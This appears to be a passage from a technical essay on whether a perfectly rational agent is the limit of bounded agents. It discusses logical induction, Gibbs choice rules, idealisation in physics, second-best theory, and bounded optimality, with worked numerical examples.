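AIXI is uncertain about its environment but is assumed to know everything that follows from its beliefs. This assumption, called logical omniscience, is also part of expected utility theory. According to the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since any statement implies a mathematical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) points out that a reasoner who obeys these laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, whether or not anyone has calculated it. So the theory cannot assign the digit a probability of one half.

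One response is to require only that the reasoner's probabilities obey the laws of probability in the limit of unlimited thought. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) objects that this puts no constraint on the probabilities at any finite stage. A reasoner could give a theorem an arbitrary probability until it found a proof, and probability 1 from then on. The requirement therefore doesn't help someone who has to bet before the calculation is finished.

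Garrabrant and colleagues describe a stronger condition in terms of a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, and the reasoner must buy and sell at them while a slow process publishes more and more proofs. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day, risking a limited amount before the proof appeared and gaining 50 cents every day after that. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy a program can calculate in polynomial time can make unlimited gains at limited risk.

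"Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists. Its algorithm simulates more and more traders, each held to a budget, and combines them into one. Every day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because a trader's purchases and sales must vary continuously with prices, so a trader that would buy at one price and sell at another does neither at some price in between.

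The prices of a logical inductor converge, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit they obey all the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. The condition also constrains the prices of sentences that nobody has proved yet, which coherence in the limit alone does not do. If a program can quickly write down a series of theorems, the probability that the inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the nth decimal digit being a 7 approaches 10%.

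In general, though, we cannot know how long to wait for a particular sentence. Suppose the sentence is "this program halts and prints 0", where the program is the one in the decision between A and B. If it does, the sentence is provable in ordinary arithmetic and its price tends to 1. If the program prints 1, the sentence is refutable and its price tends to 0. If we could calculate, for every sentence, a day by which its price was within 0.1 of its limit, we could use that day's price to choose correctly between A and B every time, which is impossible. So no logical inductor for arithmetic has a rate of convergence that a program can calculate for all sentences.

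Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor, that the algorithm wastes resources, and that it does not decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also criticizes the theory for giving no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

Programs cannot reach some ideals even in the limit. One might want a reasoner to become certain of a general statement about all numbers as it checks more cases without finding an exception, to avoid certainty where it has no proof, and to satisfy a weak form of coherence. William Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program's probabilities can converge to beliefs that meet all three conditions.

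### Learning from many decisions

Oesterheld and colleagues carry the market idea over from beliefs to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational relative to the list if it meets two conditions:

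- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it again and again by following its advice, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without bound.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a certain amount x, which varies, or a ticket that pays a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises exactly x. Since taking x always pays that amount, the agent's estimate can fall below x only finitely often. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the ticket pays 0.5 on average in the tests, which is more than promised, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same holds for promises closer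 to 0.5, such as 0.499. Since the estimates must not be too high on average, the agent must actually earn the larger of x and 0.5. It can do so only by treating the digit as a fair coin, taking the ticket when x is below 0.5 and the certain amount when x is above 0.5, with exceptions that become ever rarer.

This agent does not approach the perfectly rational one. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learning agent's average reward tends to 0.625. An agent that knew every digit would take the ticket whenever it paid 1 and x otherwise, for an average of 0.75. More time doesn't close the gap, because each round uses a more remote digit that the agent still can't compute. The agent converges to the best average its prediction methods allow, and only better methods could bring it closer to 0.75.

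Such an agent is computable, and it needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers. In each round, the hypotheses compete in an auction. Each bids the reward it promises, and the agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore runs out of money. But Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, the agent cannot run within the time limit that defines its hypotheses. If we raise the limit and add the hypotheses that fit within it, the agent again needs more time than the new limit allows. So no agent of this kind can consider every method it has time to carry out.

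The guarantee again holds only in the long run, so an agent that meets the conditions may bet foolishly on the digits of π for the first million rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a theory of how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem "cannot exist".

Their agent does better than a logically omniscient one in one kind of decision. One option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this decision, chooses the certain ½, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that chooses deterministically knows what it will do. If it is going to take the ½, the other option is worth 1, and if it is going to take the other option, that option is worth 0. Either way it takes the option worth less, so no such agent can maximise expected utility here.

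One way to avoid the problem is to randomise. If the environment cannot foresee the agent's random draws, a Gibbs agent with an even prior chooses each option half the time at every β, which makes both worth ½. Oesterheld and colleagues do not want to require rational agents to randomise, and their agent does not need to. When a hypothesis recommends the certain ½ and promises ½, the payoff always matches the promise, so the agent learns to earn at least ½ on average. Since the other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must choose the certain ½ in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

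## Is the perfectly rational agent itself a limit, or only its choices?

In most of the examples so far, a bounded agent's expected utility approaches a limit as β grows, and often its choice probabilities do too. It doesn't follow that the agent itself approaches another agent, because a sequence of numbers can have a limit even if the things they describe do not. Philosophers of physics have studied this difference in models of gases and magnets, where theorists let the number of atoms go to infinity although every real sample has finitely many.

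Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of a system, from an idealisation, which is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the first one inexactly. A stone of unit mass falling from rest through thin air has a speed of (g/k)(1 − exp(−kt)) after time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures friction. Early in the fall this speed is very nearly gt, and describing it as gt is an approximation. A stone falling in a vacuum has a speed of exactly gt, so it is an idealisation of the stone in air.

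Norton calls the step from the description to a second system "promotion", and this step can fail. For example, a colony of bacteria grows almost exponentially, and the exponential law becomes more accurate as the colony gets larger. But the law doesn't usefully describe an infinite colony, because its size is infinite at all times.

### Growing bodies and growing resources

Suppose we lengthen a sphere of radius 1 into a capsule by inserting a cylinder of length a between its two halves. The ratio of its surface area to its volume is (2πa + 4π)/(πa + 4π/3). This ratio is 3 for the original sphere and 2.12 at a = 10, and it tends to 2 as a grows. In Norton's terms, 2 is the limit property. The capsules also approach a limit system, an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is also 2. The infinite cylinder is therefore a good idealisation of a long capsule.

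The original three-option example, where only A is best, works the same way. An agent that always chooses A and has no deliberation cost has exactly the choice probabilities, expected utility and information cost that the bounded agents approach as β grows. The perfectly rational agent is therefore an idealisation of agents with a large β here.

When the sphere expands equally in every direction, its ratio of surface area to volume at radius r is 3/r, which tends to 0 as r grows. But there is no infinitely large sphere, because the points on its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and every point in space is a finite distance from it. Norton treats the ratio of 0 as a property of the whole set of finite spheres, namely the greatest lower bound of their ratios.

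The earlier decision with no best option, where each whole number n is worth 1 − 1/n, has the same structure. The agents' expected utility tends to 1, but the probability of each number tends to 0, so there is no choice for a limiting agent to make. The value 1 is the least upper bound of the utility the agents can achieve, and it still closely approximates the expected utility of an agent with a large β.

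The earlier remedy of adding an option "infinity" has a parallel in Norton's paper. We can arrange spheres along a line by their curvature, 1/r², and complete the line with a point at zero curvature. If that point represents anything, it represents a flat plane, which has no centre or inside. Likewise, an agent that chooses infinity takes an option that none of the original bounded agents had.

In Norton's last example, we stretch the sphere uniformly in one direction, so that it becomes an ellipsoid. If a is half its length, its volume is 4πa/3 and its area is close to π²a when a is large. The ratio of area to volume tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ellipsoids approach the same infinite cylinder as the capsules did, but the cylinder's ratio is 2, so the limit property is not a property of the limit system.

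An agent whose prior excludes A is a simple example of such disagreement. Its expected utility tends to 0.8, while a perfectly rational agent that can choose A gets 1.

If A and B tie and a Gibbs agent approaches a policy that chooses A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75, a perfectly rational agent could also adopt that policy. But the perfectly rational agent has many other best policies, whereas the Gibbs agent has only one at every finite β. Jhaveri and colleagues remark that when many policies are optimal, references to the properties of "an optimal policy" are ambiguous, apart from its expected value.

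Norton describes a physical system that loses uniqueness in the same way. Equal masses, joined by springs, are at rest in a row. If the row is finite, the laws of motion allow only one future, in which nothing moves. If the row is infinite, the same laws also allow the masses to start moving spontaneously. Norton constructs such a motion by prescribing a very gradual start for two neighbouring masses, then working out how the next mass must move to drive them, how the one after that must move, and so on. The construction works only in an infinite row, because the last mass in a finite row has no further neighbour to drive it.

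Physicists exclude these motions by adding a condition, such as a limit on how far the masses can move. Norton compares this to reverse engineering, because the theorist adjusts the infinite system until it behaves like the finite ones. We could do the same for the perfectly rational agent by adding a rule that it breaks ties in proportion to its prior. But nothing moves in any of the finite rows, whereas the choice rules compared earlier break the same tie in different ways. The added rule would therefore describe only some bounded agents.

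### Why the value is continuous and the choice jumps

Let t = 1/β be the price of a nat. If there are finitely many options, each with positive prior probability, the free energy changes continuously with both the policy and the price, and the set of possible policies is closed and bounded. Under these conditions, Claude Berge's maximum theorem, a standard result in mathematical economics, has two consequences:

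- The highest attainable free energy changes continuously with t, including at t = 0.
- If the best policies at positive prices approach some policy as t falls to zero, that policy is a best one at t = 0.

Both hold because a small penalty per nat, t, changes every policy's free energy only slightly. In the tied example, no policy uses more than 2.303 nats, so none loses more than 2.303t. The maximum free energy therefore lies between 1 − 2.303t and 1. A policy with an expected utility of 0.9 cannot be the best once 2.303t is below 0.1, which happens when β is above about 23.

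The converse of the theorem's second consequence is not always true, because a policy can be best at a price of zero without being close to any policy that is best at a small positive price. The table below gives the free energy of four policies in the tied example.

| Policy | t = 0.1 | t = 0.01 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in the prior's proportions (0.25 and 0.75) | 0.908 | 0.991 | 1 |
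| A and B equally often | 0.894 | 0.989 | 1 |
| Always B | 0.880 | 0.988 | 1 |
| Always A | 0.770 | 0.977 | 1 |

The four values get closer together as t falls, but they become equal only when t reaches zero. For every positive t there is exactly one best policy, which is almost the same as the one in the first row but also gives C a tiny probability. At t = 0, every mixture of A and B is best. The maximum value is therefore continuous at t = 0, while the set of optimal policies jumps from a single distribution to infinitely many.

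More can go wrong if the theorem's conditions fail. When the prior excludes A, any policy that uses A has infinite divergence, so the free energy is not continuous. The value then jumps from 0.8 to 1 when the penalty on information drops to zero. In the whole-number example, the value is still continuous, but the set of policies isn't compact and the best policies don't converge to any policy.

### Is there anything deep about the jump?

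The physicist Michael Berry takes such jumps seriously. His paper *Singular Limits* (2002) starts with someone who bites into an apple and finds part of a maggot. The smaller the part, the worse the discovery, because the person may have eaten more of the maggot. But finding no maggot isn't the worst case, because an apple without one is different in kind from an apple with a very small piece left. Berry calls such limits singular and thinks they reflect deep aspects of the scientific description of the world. The philosopher Robert Batterman went further and wrote of one such case that "no de-idealizing story is possible even in principle". A similar claim about agents would be that a perfectly rational agent's indifference is a new feature that nobody could explain by studying bounded agents.

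Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, replies to the claims about physics with a simple sequence of functions. The Nth function equals −1 up to x = −1/N, rises in a straight line to +1 at x = 1/N, and stays there. Every function in the sequence is continuous, but their limit jumps at x = 0. As N grows, the functions get steeper, and for large N they differ from the limit only in a tiny interval around zero. The limit looks mysterious if we ask only whether each function is continuous, because that answer changes abruptly. Butterfield argues that in physics, too, a weaker form of the new behaviour appears before the limit, and that only this weaker form is physically real.

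Choice between two options follows almost the same pattern. If the prior is even and A is better than B by d, then

P(A) − P(B) = tanh(βd/2)

Butterfield mentions this curve, the hyperbolic tangent, as an approximate description of how a magnet responds to an outside field. At β = 20, the agent chooses the better option at least 99% of the time when the options differ by 0.23 or more. At β = 2,000, a difference of 0.0023 is enough. The perfectly rational agent switches from B to A exactly at d = 0, and a bounded agent with a large β does nearly the same.

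Indifference also appears gradually. A policy is either exactly optimal or not, just as Butterfield's functions are either continuous or not, but we can also measure how far a policy falls short. In the tied example, an even split between A and B has a free energy about 0.144/β below the maximum, and always choosing A is about 1.386/β below it. At β = 1,400, every mixture of A and B is within 0.001 of the maximum, so an agent that ignored differences smaller than that would already be indifferent among them. We can therefore understand the perfectly rational agent's indifference from the bounded agents.

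Wayne (2012), in *Emergence and singular limits*, defends a related conclusion using an example from mechanics, the van der Pol oscillator. Its lower-level theory fully explains the higher-level properties even though there is a singular limit. These replies explain the jump, but the mixture that a bounded agent approaches still depends on its penalty.

### Defining the ideal without a limit

An infinite cylinder of radius 1 consists of all points at distance 1 from a straight line. This definition doesn't depend on stretching a sphere into a capsule. One can likewise define the perfectly rational agent without taking a limit of bounded agents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions specify what consistent preferences are, and the agent picks whatever ranks highest. Hutter also defined AIXI by a formula, and researchers worked out only later which versions of it a program can approach.

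This view handles the excluded option best. We can say that an agent stuck at 0.8 has fallen short only because we already have a standard by which 1 was available. The view also explains ties naturally. If two options are equally good, indifference is the right attitude towards them, and a preference for the 1 to 3 split comes from the information cost and the agent's habits. In the decision with no best option, the ideal still applies to preferences, since a person can rank the whole numbers, and all bets on them, without violating any of the conditions. But no choice satisfies the instruction to take the best option, so the definition specifies a set of preferences but no agent who chooses by them.

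Games are harder, because maximising expected utility doesn't constrain what a player plans to do at points the game never reaches. The defender can also require players to choose well at those points. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* describes the usual form of this requirement, in which a rational player regards opponents as rational even after they have deviated from rational play. The paper notes that theorists disagree about whether this principle is consistent.

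### The ideal as a limit and nothing else

Selten avoided this difficulty by treating a completely rational player as the limit of players who sometimes slip. Players then reach every point in the game with positive probability, so nobody has to interpret a move that should have been impossible. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* renamed Selten's 1965 requirement "subgame perfect". Treating rationality as a limit is stricter, because every equilibrium it allows is subgame perfect, but it rules out some subgame perfect equilibria.

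For a single decision among finitely many options, defining rationality as a limit of choices with slips allows exactly the same policies as expected utility theory. If one option is best, the only limit is to choose it always. If A and B tie for best, Selten's players may choose either when they don't slip, so every mixture of the two is a limit of such choices. The case for defining rationality through slips therefore depends on situations where other players' slips, or one's own later slips, affect what is best now.

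If we replace Selten's players with Gibbs agents, the limit for a tie becomes a single mixture, but that mixture depends on the prior and the form of the penalty. Anyone who accepts the ideal agent only as a limit must then either say which bounded agents to start from or accept a different ideal for each kind. When the options are the whole numbers, there is no limiting choice, so on this view the decision has no perfectly rational agent at all. That conclusion seems reasonable, but we can reach it without the limit, because no number is best.

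In *Some Remarks on Bounded Rationality*, Selten insists that a theory of bounded rationality needs an empirical basis, mainly from experiments, and that people's limits are motivational as well as cognitive. A small random slip is not much like a failure of motivation, or like the habits and shortcuts people use when they are short of time. Even if Selten's limit correctly defines a rational player, people may not approach it as they gain time or skill.

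### The ideal as a useful description

Physicists routinely treat a gas or a fluid as if it had infinitely many parts. Butterfield justifies this on the grounds that the mathematics is easier and the results are as accurate as required. Neither reason requires believing that the gas or fluid is actually infinite. The paper *unlocking limits* uses "limit key" for a rule that translates features of such a model into features of the real system. In the three-option example, such a rule would translate "always chooses A" into "chooses A with a probability as close to 1 as you like, provided β is large enough".

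By this standard, the perfectly rational agent does well when one option is best. At β = 40, which takes only about ten draws from the prior, the statement that the agent always chooses A is wrong about once in a thousand decisions. The small number of draws matters because, as Butterfield warns, many models become unrealistic long before their limit. For example, Henri Poincaré proved that as the number of red and black arcs on a roulette wheel goes to infinity, the probability of red tends to one half for any reasonably smooth pattern of bias in the spin. The arcs on a real wheel would eventually be narrower than an atom, but the theorem is still informative because the probability can be close to one half with far fewer arcs. The agent who chooses among the whole numbers, however, would need about 10⁷¹ draws at β = 10,000, which no physical agent could make.

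Norton would go further and drop the limit system altogether. We must already know the limit properties of the finite systems to judge whether an infinite system is a good idealisation of them, and those properties are all we need to describe the finite systems. The infinite system adds nothing if it agrees with those properties and misleads us if it doesn't. Ties support this advice. The limiting probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 accurately describe a Gibbs agent with a large β, but someone who modelled the agent as perfectly rational would have no reason to expect those probabilities rather than any others.

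When finite and infinite systems conflict, Norton lets the finite ones prevail. This is sensible in physics, where the aim is to describe the finite gas and the infinite system isn't a standard the gas should meet. But decision theorists also use the perfectly rational agent to assess choices, and Norton's advice works less well there. At β = 1, the agent in the original example chooses C, which is worth nothing, about 39% of the time. If the ideal only described agents with a large β, it wouldn't apply to this agent, and we couldn't use it to say that C was the worst choice available. To say that, we need a ranking of the options that holds at every β, including β = 0, and the utilities supply one before we take any limit.

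## Should a bounded agent try to get closer to the ideal?

Even if the utilities supply a standard at every β, it doesn't follow that a bounded agent should try to become more like the perfectly rational one. It is easy to run three claims together:

- The perfectly rational agent is a limit of bounded agents.
- We should judge bounded agents by the standard it sets.
- Every step towards it makes a bounded agent better.

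For one decision among finitely many options, the limit follows from the Gibbs formula, as long as the prior gives a best option nonzero probability. The other two claims, that the limit is a standard for the agent and that every step toward it is an improvement, need separate arguments. The Gibbs formula also has a limit as β goes to minus infinity, where the agent always chooses the worst option, and nobody takes that agent as a standard. Convergence doesn't show that every step is an improvement either, because we could make the agent's choices worse at every β below one million without changing the limit.

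### Cheaper information and more deliberation

Within the Gibbs family, every increase in β does raise expected utility, or at least never lowers it. Write E for expected utility under P. As shown earlier, the log-probability of option x changes with β at the rate U(x) − E, so P(x) itself changes at the rate P(x)[U(x) − E], and

dE/dβ = Σₓ U(x)P(x)[U(x) − E] = Σₓ P(x)U(x)² − E² = Var(U) ≥ 0

where Var(U) is the variance of utility under P. It is zero only if all the options that the prior allows are equally good.

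But expected utility leaves out what the agent gives up to obtain it. Suppose that each nat really costs the agent 0.2 units of utility, perhaps because thinking uses time it could spend on something else. The agent chooses by the Gibbs formula, but with a parameter b that it can set as high as it likes. The information it uses grows at the rate b·Var(U), so what it has left after paying changes at the rate

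Var(U) · (1 − 0.2b)

This is positive below b = 5 and negative above it. In the three-option example, the figures are as follows.

| b | Expected utility | Nats used | Expected utility minus 0.2 per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.092 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 0.878 | 0.931 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 1.382 | 0.666 |
| 20 | 0.990 | 2.041 | 0.581 |
| no limit | 1 | 2.303 | 0.539 |

An agent that deliberates until it is sure of A makes better choices than one that stops at b = 5, but it is worse off because the extra deliberation uses up more utility than the better choices add. Lowering the utility lost per unit of information, 1/β, never hurts a lone agent, because the derivative of the certainty equivalent with respect to β is D(P‖Q)/β², which cannot be negative. So the agent has reason to want a lower rate, but not to use more information than the current rate justifies.

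The proof also assumes that the utilities stay the same as β rises, which can fail when other agents gain resources too. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A player always gets 1 more by defecting. With uniform priors, each therefore cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(β)) and has an expected payoff of 1 + 2/(1 + exp(β)). This payoff is 2 at β = 0, 1.54 at β = 1 and 1.09 at β = 3, and it tends to 1 as β grows. Each player would gain from a higher β if the other's behaviour stayed fixed, but both get less when β rises for both.

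*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* cites a related theorem by Abraham Neyman about the prisoner's dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds. Two unbounded players always defect in equilibrium, but an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

### Repairing one defect out of two

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published "The General Theory of Second Best" in the *Review of Economic Studies* (Gradoz 2025, *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*). The best state of an economy satisfies several conditions. If one of them cannot be met, satisfying all the others is not, in general, the best remaining option. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that, as a result, when two or more conditions are violated, removing one violation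 may not improve the outcome, and adding another may improve it.

A formula with two variables is enough to see why. Let x and y measure how far something is from the ideal in two respects, and let the loss be

x² + y² + 2kxy

with k between −1 and 1. The loss is smallest when x and y are both 0. But if x is stuck at 1, the best y is −k, with a loss of 1 − k², while the "ideal" value y = 0 leaves a loss of 1. Zero remains the best value of y only if k = 0, that is, if the two respects don't interact. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematical model from its economic interpretation and extends it to abstract normative principles.

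A Gibbs agent can lower its expected utility by imitating a perfectly rational agent, which never randomises when there is a single best option. Suppose the Gibbs agent stops randomising and always chooses the option it was most likely to choose before. At β = 5 that option is B, which is not the best one, and expected utility falls from 0.878 to 0.8.

False beliefs can do more damage. Suppose the agent has a fourth option, D, which is worth nothing but which it believes is worth 1.2. D has a prior probability of 0.001, and C's prior is reduced to 0.599. The agent applies the Gibbs formula to the values it believes the options have, and the table shows the true expected utility of its choices.

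| β | Agent overrates D | Agent values D correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.867 | 0.878 |
| 9 | 0.897 | 0.933 |
| 20 | 0.652 | 0.990 |
| 40 | 0.032 | 0.9998 |

This agent has a false belief and limited resources. More resources still help it up to about β = 9. Beyond that, they hurt it by making it better at finding D, and by β = 40 it does far worse than it would by following its habits. If V is the utility the agent believes in and U the true one, the derivative of true expected utility with respect to β is the covariance of U and V under P. The variance in the earlier proof is the special case V = U. More resources therefore help as long as, among the options the agent still chooses, the ones it believes are better tend to be better.

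A defender of the ideal can reply that an agent should allow for its own mistakes. If V(x) is the average of U(x) given everything the agent knows, then expected utility under V equals the average U the agent gets over cases like this one, and the original proof applies again. That seems right, but an agent with such a V already meets one of the ideal's more demanding conditions.

Economists disagree about how much practical guidance the theory leaves. Yew-Kwang Ng holds that, under quite general conditions, it is best to satisfy the ideal conditions piecemeal when neither the best nor the second-best state is achievable. This works in the loss formula if x is stuck at 1 and k is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, because the expected loss is then 1 + y² and y = 0 is the best choice. Lipsey disputes Ng's conclusion in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), arguing that the effect of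 any one change depends on its context. He had already argued in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007) that general rules for piecemeal improvement often rest on models that make false empirical assumptions and include only a few of the actual distortions. For the agent that overrates D, Ng's advice would work only while β is below about 9.

### Approximating coherent beliefs

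Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) defends approximating the ideal in the case of belief. Ideally rational credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1, obey the laws of probability. Staffel argues that credences closer to this ideal are generally more accurate and better at guiding action, provided that closeness is measured in a suitable way.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't. She would pay up to 0.7 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains and up to 0.5 for one that returns 1 if it doesn't. Together the bets always return 1, so a bookmaker who sells her both at those prices is certain to gain 0.2 (philosophers call this a Dutch book). If she lowers both credences by 0.1, the sure loss disappears. She also becomes more accurate in either weather, since the sum of her squared errors falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if it rains and from 0.74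 to 0.72 if it doesn't. Each equal reduction up to that point is an improvement. Lowering both by 0.05, for example, halves the sure loss and gives part of the gain in accuracy.

Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* restates Staffel's result that, for any incoherent credences, *some* nudge towards coherence is guaranteed to bring both benefits. Konek thinks the strategy needs a small adjustment. Other nudges are not guaranteed to bring both benefits. If the same person moves to 0.9 for rain and 0.2 against, her credences add up to 1.1, which is closer to 1 than before, but her squared error on a dry day nearly doubles, to 1.45.

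Following an ideal agent's rules is also different from getting closer to its state. *Should I pretend I'm perfect?* (Staffel 2017) argues that rules that suit ideal thinkers do not always give the best results for others, in forming beliefs as in action. The standard rule for learning shows how this can happen. Under this rule, a thinker who learns E sets her credence in H to her old credence in "H and E" divided by her old credence in E. If she gave 0.3 to "H and E" and 0.3 to "not H and E", she should have given 0.6 to E. If she gave E only 0.4, the rule leaves her with 0.75 for both H and not H. Her first two credences added up to 0.2 more than her credence in E, but her new ones add up to 0.5 more than the 1 that coherence requires. If she had divided by the sum of the first two credences instead, she would have ended with 0.5 for each. The two methods give the same result for a coherent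 thinker.

Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, questions whether we can measure how far someone's beliefs are from the ideal. To do so, we have to imagine an ideal thinker with the same evidence. But a person may know that she regularly makes mistakes in probability, and sensibly defer to experts because of it. No ideal thinker could know this about itself, so none could share her evidence. Daoust considers limiting the comparison to requirements that don't depend on evidence, such as the laws of probability. The comparison would then still work in the rain example, but it would leave out most of what Bayesians require. For the choice problems here, the comparison is usually safe, because A is the best option whatever the agent knows about itself. It becomes doubtful when self-knowledge affects what to do, for instance when an agent that knows it may overrate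 options like D has to decide whether to deliberate further.

### Which limits count as excuses?

Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* defends the ideal as a standard without claiming that getting closer to it is always better. On Carr's account, what someone ought to do depends on a ranking of possibilities and on which circumstances we hold fixed. The person ought to do whatever ranks highest among the possibilities left open. For example, a borrower ought to return her library books by six, but if we hold fixed that it is twenty to six and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. These claims don't conflict, because they use the same ranking but hold different circumstances fixed. Similarly, ideal and ordinary standards of rationality share a ranking, but the ideal standard holds no cognitive limits fixed.

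Carr argues that everything below the top of this ranking depends on convention. People need shared, manageable rules of reasoning so that they can trust one another's conclusions, and several sets of rules would serve equally well. The second-best way to think is therefore not always the one closest to the best. For example, suppose a person goes straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid and an ideal thinker could make it, but by ordinary standards it counts as a lucky guess.

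In political philosophy, Amartya Sen objected that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. The objection has some force for choice. Once we have the utilities, we can compare the expected utility of any two policies, including two bad ones, without adopting a convention. Carr's argument about excuses transfers better. She finds no principled line between the limits we forgive, such as a poor memory, and those we criticise, such as bias. The Gibbs agent raises the same question. If we hold both β = 1 and the agent's habits fixed, it ought to choose by the Gibbs formula, which gives an expected utility of 0.524. If we hold only β fixed, it ought to have acquired the habit of choosing A, which yields 1 and requires no deliberation. Whether this agent is rational therefore depends on whether we excuse its habits, as we do when we judge it by its free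 energy.

### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs the best program its machine can execute. This standard treats the machine as fixed, so it excuses the agent for the machine's limits but not for any flaw in the program. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* contrasts this with a chess program that searches until it finds the right move. Such a program is rational in principle, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it keeps searching after it has lost on time.

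In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, three decision procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within the next 10 seconds, and an agent with no answer by then gets nothing. The most accurate procedure meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.21. The middle one's is 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. On a machine twice as fast, the most accurate procedure would have an expected value of 0.455 and the middle one 0.375. A faster machine can always imitate a slower one, so the best achievable result for a lone agent never gets worse as machines improve. But the best program may change completely, and one that resembles the ideal can be the wrong choice until the machine is fast enough. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but say they cannot prove, that simple designs which are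 rational in principle make poor starting points for finding bounded-optimal ones. They also agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar standard to people. In resource-rational analysis, they look for the mental strategy with the highest expected utility minus a penalty for computation, among the strategies a human brain can carry out. An apparent error can be reasonable by this standard. For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial number tend to stop too close to it, and on this account they stop when further adjustment would gain less than the time is worth. The Gibbs agent's pull towards its prior has the same explanation. But almost any behaviour is optimal for some choice of strategies and penalties, so researchers can test the analysis only if they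 fix both independently of the behaviour they want to explain.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer wants a sharper break with the ideal. Ortega and colleagues describe the heuristics approach, which he developed with Selten and others, as abandoning general principles of optimality for collections of simple rules. Gigerenzer's main argument is that ignoring information can improve a judgement as well as save effort. Suppose a restaurant forecasts demand for Mondays and Tuesdays, whose true averages differ by 0.2 of the week-to-week standard deviation. If it forecasts each day from that day's own record over n weeks, the average squared error in its estimate is 1/n. If it ignores the difference and pools the two records, the error is 0.01 + 1/(2n). After ten weeks, the error is 0.06 with pooling and 0.10 without. Pooling remains more accurate until week 50, even though only the separate estimates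 converge on the true averages as n grows.

A Bayesian can answer that someone who knew how much weekdays typically differ would partially pool the records and reduce the error after ten weeks to about 0.058. Gigerenzer replies that people often don't know such things, and the small improvement suggests that they lose little by using the simple rule. Both sides measure success by the accuracy of the forecast, but they disagree about whether the ideal helps anyone achieve it. Philosophers have a similar dispute about knowledge. Robin McKenna's *Non-Ideal Epistemology* (2023) mostly treats ideal and non-ideal theories as having different targets, while Karlan's *On non-ideal individual epistemology* sketches how non-ideal theorists could oppose ideal theory more directly.

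Ortega and colleagues regard perfect rationality as a good approximation when there are few options, and bounded rationality as a good approximation when there are many. Their example is the search for the longest straw. With a handful of straws, one measures them all and takes the longest. With a huge, disordered pile, there is no obviously better method than picking at random until a straw is long enough. In their simulation with a million policies, an agent at β = 50 inspects about 99 of them and obtains a utility of 0.98. Inspecting all the others would add 0.02, which is worthwhile only if each inspection uses up less than 0.00000002 of utility. The number of options matters here because inspections use up utility. If they didn't, the agent should inspect every option, however many there were.
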